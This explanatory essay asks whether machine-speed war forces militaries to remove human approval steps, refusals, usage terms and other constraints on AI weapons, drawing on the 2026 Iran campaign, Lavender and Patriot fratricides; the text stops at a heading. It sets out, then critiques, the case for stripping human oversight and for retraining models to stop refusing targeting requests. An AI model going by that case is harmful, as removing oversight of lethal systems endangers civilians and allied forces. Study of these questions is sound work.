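# Whether war forces militaries to remove behavioural constraints from AI

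## The argument and the constraints it targets

Armed forces limit what their AI systems are allowed to do. A missile battery may need an officer's approval before it fires, a drone's software may keep it inside a fixed area, and a contract may rule out certain uses of a commercial language model on a military network. A behavioural constraint is any such limit, whether it comes from training, software, orders or contract. Some soldiers, officials and company heads argue that war at machine speed will force militaries to give up these constraints, because a military that keeps them will lose to one that doesn't.

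The argument has four premises:

1. Speed decides engagements.
2. Constraints cost speed or capability.
3. Rivals will drop their constraints.
4. Dropping a constraint yields a net gain, even after counting the harm that removal does to one's own side.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. An engagement may be decided by ammunition or by who found whom first, and a few seconds may change nothing. A constraint may add no delay because another part of the process is slower, or because a commander gave approval hours earlier. A rival may keep its limits for its own reasons, such as keeping control of its officers. A faster force may still end up worse off if the constraint it dropped was preventing fratricide (killing or injuring one's own or allied forces) or keeping an ally in the coalition.

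Without the premise about rivals, a military might benefit from removing a constraint, but nothing would force it to. Each premise needs its own test: measured times for speed and delay, the record of what rivals have fielded, and a count of what is lost when constraints are removed. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument about 41% (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The premises are not quite independent, since a rival has more reason to drop its limits if speed decides battles, so the right figure would be somewhat higher, but still well below 80%.

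### From Boyd's loop to hyperwar

John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot turned theorist, described combat as a cycle. Each side observes, orients itself (makes sense of what it has observed), decides and acts, then starts again in a situation that its action has changed. The side that completes this "OODA loop" faster leaves its opponent reacting to circumstances that have already passed. To gain this advantage, a force needs to be faster than its opponent, but not necessarily as fast as its machines allow.

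In "On Hyperwar", a 2017 article in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, the retired US Marine general John R. Allen and Amir Husain, head of the AI company SparkCognition, defined hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the loop, as quoted by the American Security Project. Allen later told a US defence audience that the time needed to complete the loop was increasingly likely to fall to near zero, according to a summary by NSI (2021). Other military writers took up the idea. A commentary published by the U.S. Naval Institute predicted that robotic systems would fight at speeds human cognition cannot match, and *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* treats the compression of the loop as an unavoidable effect of automation. In *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, Watson (2026) argues that AI unsettles the older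 measures of lethality (range, payload, accuracy, firepower), under which people determined when and how to apply force.

Hyperwar is a forecast and not a measurement of real engagements. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017) describes the original article as a series of vignettes, or imagined scenes. Allen and Husain, who wrote that article, did not conclude that constraints should be removed. Their *AI Will Change War* (2021) called on the United States to reorganise itself so that it could adopt safer and more explainable AI.

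By 2026 official documents also stressed speed, though officials often meant how fast new systems reach the troops. On January 9 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since 2025, issued three memoranda on AI and data, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises. The strategy memorandum calls military AI a race in which "speed wins", as GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports. The memorandum also creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said that the department now treats barriers, including test and evaluation, as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient AI development*. All of this concerns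 delivery, which takes months. It is not evidence that an operator who must approve a shot loses the engagement, which takes seconds or minutes.

The revised US doctrine on targeting comes much closer to making the argument. The Pentagon approved it in April 2026 without publishing it, and Bloomberg News obtained a copy. The doctrine states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", as quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. This combines the argument's premises about speed and rivals, but presents the conclusion only as a possibility. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine is therefore weak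 evidence of what US forces do, though it does indicate what US planners expect.

People who reject the conclusion can accept the premise about speed. UA.News' *UNIDIR Director Geiss warns of approaching machine warfare* reports that Robin Geiss, who directs the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, warned that competition in military AI is mainly about shortening the time between detecting a target and opening fire.

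### The case for removal, as its holders would put it

A careful officer who holds this view would first point out that a crew waiting for permission to fire may be killed by an incoming missile, and that those deaths matter as much as deaths from a mistaken shot. Review processes record mistaken shots well but late ones poorly. Hegseth's September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone weapons corrects for this by calling on commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

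The officer would then question the value of this approval. If fifty drones arrive within a minute, a person who must approve each engagement has about a second per drone, too little time to judge anything. The approval step then delays the force's response without adding any judgement. On this view, it is better for commanders to think hard beforehand and let the machine carry out their decisions. The commander who switched the weapon on would still be responsible for it, so removing the approval step would not make the battle lawless. AI might even reduce error. The April doctrine predicts that AI will corroborate targeting data across several platforms, and targeting specialists have suggested automatic checks against public maps to flag anomalies for a person to review.

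Finally, no military can verify a rival's restraint. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a given attack. A software setting can also change overnight. A planner who wrongly assumes that the other side will keep its limits risks soldiers' lives and may lose the war, which would leave the victor to decide which limits survive.

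This argument is serious, and it is strongest for defence against incoming weapons, where time is short and the target is usually a machine. It applies poorly to a strike that a staff plans over hours or days, where the need for speed can be cited to justify removing a limit even though the enemy is not forcing the pace. It also shows only that a planner must prepare for a rival without limits, not that the planner must drop limits first.

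### Five kinds of constraint

A proposal to "remove the constraint" can mean five different things, and different people have the power to carry each of them out.

An **approval step** is a point at which a person must give permission before the system continues, especially before it fires. Ukraine's defence ministry describes interceptor drones that work this way against Shahed-type attack drones. Outlook India reports that the operator picks the incoming drone and gives the command to engage, and the interceptor then flies much of the interception by itself.

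**Rules of engagement** are a commander's orders on when, where and against whom force may be used. For example, an order might allow a battery to fire on an aircraft only after the aircraft has shown hostile intent. These orders bind the people who operate a weapon, however automatic the weapon is. Under the April targeting doctrine, commanders remain answerable for following them whatever automated tool they use.

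**Engineered limits** are bounds on area, time or class of targets that designers or operators build into the system. For example, a loitering munition might search one valley for twenty minutes, only for armoured vehicles, and then disable itself. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) includes such limits among its draft elements for an international instrument. It asks states to restrict what types of target a weapon may engage by itself, for how long, over what area and how many times. It also asks them to ensure that the system cannot significantly alter its own mission parameters without human intervention. States adopted a later version in September 2026, after the United States and Russia insisted on changes. That version dropped the references to predictability and reliability, according to Human Rights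 Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

A **refusal** is when an AI model declines a request because its training or safeguards treat it as off limits. For example, a language model might decline an analyst's request to rank named people for a strike. A commander cannot order the model to comply; someone has to retrain it or change its safeguards. The January strategy bears on this layer because, in a passage that Defense One (2026) quotes, it bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. The passage concerns the truthfulness of answers and does not mention refusals, so it is debatable whether a refusal to help with targeting counts as such tuning.

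**Usage terms** are a developer's contractual or published rules on what customers may do with its model. Anthropic, which supplies AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, has insisted that people make the final decision to use force, while the January strategy tells officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts.

Removing one of these constraints leaves the others in place. A model may still refuse requests under a contract that permits any lawful use, because the contract does not change its training. If the developer retrains it, the weapon's software may still confine it to one area, and the commander's rules of engagement and Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, still apply. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum, for example, speeds the delivery of weapons to bases. It directs reviewers to finish most legal reviews within ten days and forbids the services to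 repeat a safety review when the system and its use have not changed. But the department's release, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, states that existing rules on operational use do not change.

The constraints depend on one another, however. If the approval step is removed, no person checks the rules of engagement at the moment of firing. Either software has to apply the rules, or the officer who activates the weapon has to foresee the cases in which they will matter. The rules still exist, but the software or the officer may enforce them less well than the approval step did. Anyone judging a proposal to remove a constraint should ask which of the remaining constraints will serve its purpose.

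The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, underlies all five, and neither a commander nor a supplier can waive it. Distinction requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target or choosing another time. These duties fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, as the GGE on LAWS's draft affirms, and never on the machine.

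### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. It does this by sensing heat, shape, movement or speed and comparing the readings with a target profile, which does not require AI. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

Under supervised autonomy, also called "human on the loop", a system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, an air-defence system in automatic engagement mode fires at tracks that meet preset criteria unless an operator stops it. With an approval step, it would not fire until the operator approved. Pre-authorisation is human approval given in advance for a class of targets within a stated area and time.

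Targeting aids and terminal guidance software also come up often in these debates, although neither makes a weapon autonomous. A targeting aid proposes or ranks targets for people to decide on. Israel's military describes its data-processing tools this way, saying that analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike. Terminal guidance steers a weapon through the last part of its flight, and the Ukrainian interceptors use it after the operator has chosen a target.

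The gap between terminal guidance and target selection by software can be narrow. In a drone strike that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, Russian operators directed the drone towards a petrol station, and its onboard software then apparently chose the specific object to hit, probably propane tanks. This account, which Outlook India takes from a *New York Times* investigation, relies on Ukrainian officials, specialists and recovered wreckage, and Russia has not confirmed it. If the account is right, the software went beyond terminal guidance by choosing a target within the area people had selected.

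Official definitions differ on where such cases fall. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, compares several. One covers weapons that "select and engage" targets without human intervention, while the chair of the UN expert group used "identify, select, and engage". The second is narrower because a weapon must perform all three tasks unaided to count. Delegates were still reworking this part of the text in September 2025, when the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed its own wording on the critical functions, according to Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. States have also never agreed on "human in the loop" and its variants as legal categories.

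Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that 128 states accepted a non-binding text in September 2026, which settled some of this for the purposes of the talks. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair put two understandings on record. The first is that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On that reading, an air-defence system with an automatic mode meets the definition even when its crew fires every shot by hand. The second is that the definition distinguishes a specific group chosen by the people planning an attack, such as a particular enemy formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. Authorising a class in advance therefore does not take a weapon outside the definition.

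At the same session, Türkiye recorded its view that the text allows autonomous functions within parameters a human has authorised beforehand and does not require constant direct control. The two positions are compatible, since the chair was describing which weapons fall under the definition and Türkiye was describing which uses states are still allowed. In November a review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument but did not decide its legal force, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Until states agree on something firmer, a claim that a rival "already fields autonomous weapons" can be true under the capability test even if the rival's crews still approve the weapons' shots.

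## Working out what an approval step costs in time

An approval step slows an engagement only if the crew has no time to spare for it. A time budget shows whether that is so. It covers everything that has to happen between the moment a sensor could first see the threat and the last moment at which a hit would still help:

1. Detection: a sensor registers an object.
2. Tracking: repeated readings give the object's course and speed.
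3. Identification: the crew or its software works out what the object is.
4. Approval: a person permits the shot.
5. Weapon flight: the weapon launches and travels to the target.

The slack is the time available minus the time taken by every step except approval. If approval takes longer than the slack, the shot comes too late and the engagement is lost because of the approval step. If approval fits within the slack, removing it makes the shot earlier, which may or may not help.

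### A missile coming over the horizon

Ship defence is the hardest case for anyone who wants to keep the approval step. A missile that skims the sea stays hidden from the ship's radar until it clears the curve of the Earth. From a height h, the horizon lies at a distance of √(2rh), where r is the Earth's radius. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers usually allow for this by using four-thirds of the true radius, or about 8,500 km. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, the expression becomes 4.12√h. The antenna and the missile each have a horizon, and the two distances add up:

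d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

An antenna 20 m high can therefore detect a missile flying at a height of 5 m from about 27.6 km away. The missile covers that distance in 92 seconds at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, and in 31 seconds at 900 m/s.

Suppose detection and tracking take 8 seconds and identification takes 5. Suppose also that the ship must hit the missile at least 5 km out, and that its interceptor takes 2 seconds to launch and then averages 1,000 m/s. These round numbers are illustrative, and a real calculation needs measured times for the specific ship.

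| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon to ship | 92 s | 31 s |
| Less the last 5 km | −17 s | −6 s |
| Less detection and tracking | −8 s | −8 s |
| Less identification | −5 s | −5 s |
| Less launch and interceptor flight | −7 s | −7 s |
| **Left for approval** | **55 s** | **5 s** |

On the same ship with the same crew, an officer who takes ten seconds to approve the shot has plenty of time against the slower missile but is too late to stop the faster one.

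A crew with time to spare can also check whether the first interceptor hit and fire again if it missed. If each check takes 5 seconds, the ship can fire three interceptors in succession at the slower missile, even with a single ten-second approval at the start. The ship gets one shot at the faster missile whether or not anyone has to approve it.

A ship can also gain time without removing the approval step. Raising the antenna from 20 to 30 m adds about 4.6 seconds against the faster missile, nearly as much as the time available for approval. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m could in principle detect the missile from about 235 km, which would add 230 seconds if the radar could pick the missile out against the sea and pass the track to the ship. When a ship without such help faces a fast missile, there is a real case for letting the system fire by itself, and navies have built automatic modes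 into Phalanx and Aegis for such attacks.

### Forty drones in a minute

With a swarm, the number of approvals matters more than the time each one takes. If 40 drones arrive over 60 seconds and each approval takes 5 seconds, the approvals need 200 seconds of operator time. One operator has only 60 seconds, so the battery needs four operators (200 ÷ 60 ≈ 3.3, rounded up). If the display lets an operator approve firing on ten drones at once, still in 5 seconds, the four approvals take 20 seconds and one operator is enough.

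This assumes that the drones arrive evenly spaced. If all 40 appear at once, the four operators approve the last one after 50 seconds, by which time a drone flying at 50 m/s has come 2.5 km closer. With groups of ten, they approve the last group after 20 seconds, when it has come 1 km closer.

The launcher may also be slower than the operators. If it can fire only once every four seconds, it needs 160 seconds for 40 drones. Two operators can approve all 40 in 100 seconds while it fires, so the launcher waits only for the first approval. Removing the approval step would then save five seconds in total, and adding a second launcher would save more time.

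With pre-authorisation, a commander approves fire before the attack. The approval might cover any object that enters a given sector from the east between 02:00 and 04:00, below 500 m and within a stated range of speeds. The crew then spends no time on approval when the drones arrive, but a person has still decided what the battery may shoot and had hours to think about it.

Both methods have drawbacks. An operator who approves ten tracks together judges whether they look like a group, and may miss a friendly drone among them. A commander who approves a class in advance cannot know that a medical helicopter will cross the sector at 03:10. The officer in the previous section who had one second per drone was right that he could not judge each one, but he considered only individual approval or none, and left out the options in between.

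### Strikes that a staff plans

Most strikes on land allow far more time. If a staff takes 20 minutes to go from finding a target to hitting it, and the final approval takes 30 seconds, removing that approval saves 2.5% of the time. To halve the total, the staff has to find savings in the other 19.5 minutes.

Seck (2026) reports in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* that during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, US Air Force Special Operations Command used AI to convert top-secret intelligence about threats to an aircraft's crew to a lower classification and deliver it to cockpits in two or three seconds. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, who heads the command, told a Senate committee that people would have taken 20 to 30 minutes, which makes the AI process at least 400 times faster. He also said the tool had saved many aircraft, but the command has not published data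 to support this.

This case partly supports those who want fewer human steps. Conley said that his team put people "on the loop" where they had previously taken part throughout the process, so the team saved time by taking people out of a sequence of steps. But those steps handled classified information, where a mistake would have exposed a secret or misinformed a crew, and nobody had to give up approval of a shot to save that time.

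### Delays before the weapon is even switched on

Some approvals come weeks or months before any engagement. In January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general reported on drone incursions at US bases, after visits to ten installations and activities (DoD Inspector General, 2026). The inspector general concluded that "a large percentage of installations" had no operational approval to use counter-drone systems, and officials within the same service gave differing accounts of the policy, according to DefenseScoop (2026). A spokesman for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work, did not dispute the findings but said some of the information was 18 months old.

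In his counter-drone memorandum of September 28, 2026, Hegseth told officials to speed up two permissions besides the safety and legal reviews: the authority to connect a system to military networks and operate it, and the right to use radio frequencies. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that the first took months and that Hegseth wants it to take days or weeks for tested systems. Officials must accept existing test results and clearances from other services, and may issue interim approvals where tests indicate low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov. If an approving office does not answer within 30 days, the requester reports the delay to Hegseth's office.

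None of this shortens the time between seeing a drone and shooting at it. A base that waits 90 days for permission to operate its system loses 7.8 million seconds, as much time as 1.5 million five-second approvals. Its commander can rightly complain that waiting for permission leaves the base undefended, but would gain almost nothing from a weapon that fires without human approval. Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones, but the restrictions he changed govern paperwork, frequencies and network access.

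Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, explains that the corrected guidance, dated November 5, mainly changed who handles legal reviews. It also tells senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone systems as a "risk of inaction". This makes the risk of waiting visible, but it also makes refusing a request more work than approving it, since every denial needs a written reason, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's reprint of the official release.

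### Maven and the pace of the Iran campaign

Targeting aids have shortened the work before approval far more than approval itself. The best-known American one is the Maven Smart System, built mainly by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, sensor data and information about troops, and turns a detected threat into options for a commander (Newsmax, *AI at War*, 2026). Users can question it in ordinary language through Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude also generated proposed targets in the Iran campaign, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026). *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) also reports that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven.

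The command's head, Adm. Brad Cooper, said in March that AI tools had cut processes from hours or days to seconds. DefenseScoop also quotes him as saying that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and notes that he named no particular system. Other figures vary. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* puts the older cycle at up to 72 hours and the new one at a few hours, while Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports that targeting information that once took 12 hours now arrives in under a minute. The figures probably cover different parts of the process. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Newsmax on Maven's performance.

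If Cooper's account is right, US forces gained this speed while keeping the approval step, which is evidence against the claim that they must drop it to go faster. We cannot tell from his account how carefully people reviewed each target.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have had longer for each target, because several teams can work at once and staff can prepare the targets for an opening attack long before it begins. Over the whole 38 days, half an hour of review for each of the 13,000 targets would have taken about 171 hours of work a day, or 15 reviewers on twelve-hour shifts. A command that can fly hundreds of strikes a day can find 15 reviewers, so if reviews took less than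 half an hour, someone chose to make them shorter.

Comparisons with earlier wars need similar care. Jessica Dorsey, who studies military AI at Utrecht University, points out that US forces hit about 2,000 targets in Iran in four days, as many as the coalition against Islamic State hit in its first six months (Banker.bg, *AI "държи изпити" на бойното поле в Иран*, 2026). AI probably explains part of the difference, but Iran also has airfields, missile sites and headquarters that planners can list in advance, while Islamic State had few such sites.

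By July, Cooper had told Washington that US forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets in Iran, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). A force that has run out of worthwhile targets gains nothing from faster approval. Iran was still striking US forces in November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

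### Lavender and the twenty-second review

Reports about Israel's war in Gaza contain the most specific public claim about review time. In April 2024 two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army treated its output almost as an order in the early weeks of the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly checking that the target was male. The army had reportedly examined a sample and found that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

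The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that the target meets the legal definition and the army's own rules.

The two accounts conflict on what analysts did, and only logs of how long each review lasted and how often analysts rejected a name could settle the question. Israel has not published any. The 20-second figure comes from one officer and may not describe other units. Still, the broad agreement among six sources deserves some weight, and many analysts may not have followed the rule that they must examine each target independently. Later articles have stated the error figure with more certainty. Republic World, for example, presents 10% as Lavender's known false positive rate without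 giving a source or the Israeli reply.

If the officers' account is accurate, the enemy's speed did not force the short reviews. Twenty seconds for each of 37,000 people comes to about 206 hours. Five minutes each would have taken about 3,100 hours, which ten analysts on twelve-hour shifts could finish in 26 days. Five minutes may still be too little for a decision to kill someone, but the war lasted long enough for reviews far longer than 20 seconds.

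### How review becomes nominal

Review is nominal when a person still has to approve each attack but cannot realistically refuse. Lack of time is the obvious cause. Reviewers may also see only the data that the software used, so the same errors can mislead them. People learn to stop checking a tool that is usually right, and reviewers refuse less often when they have to justify refusals but not approvals. Antena 3's *Războiul din Iran anunță o eră a bombardamentelor bazate pe AI*, citing *The Guardian*, reports that David Leslie of Queen Mary University of London warns of "cognitive off-loading", in which people feel detached from a decision because a machine did the thinking.

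Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made a similar point to the US Congress's human rights commission in September 2026. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes her as saying, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She judges control by whether the person has enough information, time and ability to challenge the recommendation.

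The strike on a girls' school in Minab, on the first day of the Iran war, may be a case of failed review. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor describes media reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, however, and Banker.bg noted in March that it was unclear whether AI played any part. If outdated intelligence was the cause, the reviewer would have needed a recent image or a second source, rather than more time with the same file. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can produce the same errors faster.

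There is little evidence so far that AI itself will reduce such errors. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early US use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians.

A military can test whether its review catches errors or exists in name only. It can plant known errors among the proposed targets, with safeguards so that nobody fires at them, and count how many the reviewers catch. It can also compare the reviewers' rejection rate with the tool's error rate. If 100 of every 1,000 targets the tool proposes are wrong and reviewers reject only 10 of the 1,000, at least 90 wrong targets get through.

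People who want to remove the approval step can fairly cite nominal review, but the same finding also supports giving reviewers more time or better information. To show whether there is room for this, the time budget needs to include both how long approval takes now and how long a reviewer needs to catch a reasonable share of errors. For the fast missile, the time a reviewer needs may exceed the time to spare, and then human judgement has to come earlier, through pre-authorisation. For a strike planned over hours, there is usually enough time for either length of review.

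### Common mistakes in time budgets

The most common mistake is to time only the human step. Approval delays a shot only if everything else is ready before the officer answers. In an exercise, an officer might take eight seconds to approve a shot, while the launcher takes ten seconds to turn towards the target. If both start at the same time, automating the approval would save no time, because the shot would still have to wait for the launcher.

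A time budget can also undercount the human step by leaving out the time it takes to reach the right person. A request may spend three minutes passing through two headquarters before an officer decides on it in five seconds. Giving the decision to someone closer reduces this delay. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* describes such a change, made in December 2025, when a single memorandum replaced about ten older ones and confirmed that commanders on the spot have discretion to act against threatening drones. This keeps the decision with people while reducing how many of them have to be asked.

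Measures of the whole chain can't isolate the effect of any one part, such as an approval step. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, the US Navy's new AI strategy uses "Mean Time to Effect", the time from capturing new data to a military response or adaptation. This is a sensible way to judge a navy's overall progress, but a fall in the figure could come from faster networks, better software or fewer approvals.

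The average approval time is most misleading when there is little slack. If approval takes 3 seconds in nine cases out of ten and 20 seconds in the tenth, when the officer is busy, the average is 4.7 seconds. That fits within the 5 seconds available against the fast missile, yet one missile in ten gets through because approval comes too late. The crew needs to know how often approval takes longer than the slack allows, and a backup officer for the tenth case might solve the problem without removing the step.

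## What automatic air-defence modes show about speed and friendly fire

A crew may have five seconds or less to approve a shot against the fastest missiles. Navies and armies built automatic engagement modes during the Cold War to deal with this problem. The US Navy has used the Phalanx gun since 1980 and the Aegis combat system since 1983, and the US Army began fielding its Patriot missile system in 1984. All three can fire without anyone approving the individual shot, so four decades of experience show what armed forces gain and lose when they remove that step.

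### How the three systems work

Phalanx is a ship's last defence, a 20 mm gun with its own radars and an effective range of about 1.5 km. A missile flying at 300 m/s covers that distance in five seconds. In automatic mode the gun goes through a fixed sequence:

1. A search radar picks up a contact.
2. The computer checks whether the contact is approaching, whether its speed lies within set limits and whether it could still turn to hit the ship.
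3. If so, a second radar tracks the contact and the gun opens fire.
4. The radar follows both the target and the stream of bullets, and the computer corrects the aim.
5. When the target no longer poses a threat, the gun stops and looks for the next one.

Phalanx does not check contacts for an identification signal, so a friendly aircraft that approaches the ship in certain ways can meet its criteria for a target. The gun holds about 1,550 rounds, enough for roughly 20 seconds of fire at its maximum rate of 75 a second.

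Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and longer-range missiles. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes four settings for the system. In three of them, a person has to act before a missile leaves the ship. The fourth, Auto-Special, is fully automatic and follows rules the crew entered beforehand. A hypothetical rule covers unidentified tracks that approach from the north faster than 250 m/s, below 100 m and within 25 km.

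Patriot protects troops and bases on land against aircraft and ballistic missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes, a semi-automatic one with an approval step and an automatic one without. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had more than 35 years' experience with Patriot and similar systems. He criticises the automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, because it gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement without taking over completely.

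| | Phalanx | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enables it | The captain, or an officer with the captain's authority | The captain | The battery's crew, under orders from above |
| What it fires at | Close, approaching objects within set speed limits | Tracks that meet the crew's own rules | Tracks that match the profile of a hostile missile |
| When it ends | When someone changes the setting or the ammunition runs out | When someone deactivates the rules | When someone changes the mode |
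| How an operator stops it | A hold-fire control | Breaking off one engagement, or turning a key that blocks every launch | Halting the engagement, or aborting the missile in flight |

Public descriptions of the three systems mention no built-in timer that ends automatic mode, so orders set the limit on how long it runs. If a captain enables Auto-Special for a night attack and nobody turns it off, the same rules still apply when friendly helicopters return at dawn.

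Leaving a system out of automatic mode can also lead to deaths. In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby and never fired. Automatic mode might have given the crew a chance, although the gun sat near the stern and may not have had a clear line of fire. The opposite error happened in February 1991, when the battleship USS Missouri released chaff (metal strips that confuse radar) to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Several rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody was hurt.

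### How Patriot crews came to rely on automatic mode

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the engagement logic in Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly objects fly there, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept almost any risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among airliners, friendly jets and helicopters.

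Hawley's early studies supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. He calls the software "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode at all. The Army therefore kept the approval step even though it had a faster setting and faced a well-armed Soviet rival.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles because those engagements were too fast and complex for a person to take part in each step. Hawley recounts anecdotes of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down. He believes this experience made the Army complacent. In 1992 he urged the Army's system and training developers to be cautious with automatic mode, without success.

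### The Tornado over Kuwait

On March 22, 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry.

The battery's crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming at them. The system had sent the track an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed.

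The inquiry found that several safeguards had failed together. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that its crew did not know about. The battery could have queried a second, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because programmers had based them on the many types in use around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The planners of the Tornado's return route had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

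The crew had about one minute to decide. The board concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Army trainers had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but spent little time teaching them to recognise false alarms.

The published summary does not give the battery's engagement mode, but it describes a crew that decided to fire. The crew would have had to approve the shot in semi-automatic mode and could have stopped it in automatic mode. In either case, a person had time to prevent the error but was looking at a mistaken label, presented as certain, with little else to check it against. The board thought a better view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

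### The F/A-18 and the F-16

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any further shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This in effect added an approval step in the middle of a war, but the step failed less than two weeks later.

On April 2 radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that the tactical director at battalion headquarters, wanting only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries below him were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure, and the first available launcher fired. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

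An Army board recommended reprimanding the director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board's reasoning showed hindsight bias. Either way, the standby arrangement gave an ordinary preparatory order the effect of an order to fire, and an approval step works only if the person giving approval knows they are doing so.

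In a third case, a US Air Force F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted the aircraft, according to FlightGlobal (2004). The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site.

### What the Defense Science Board recommended

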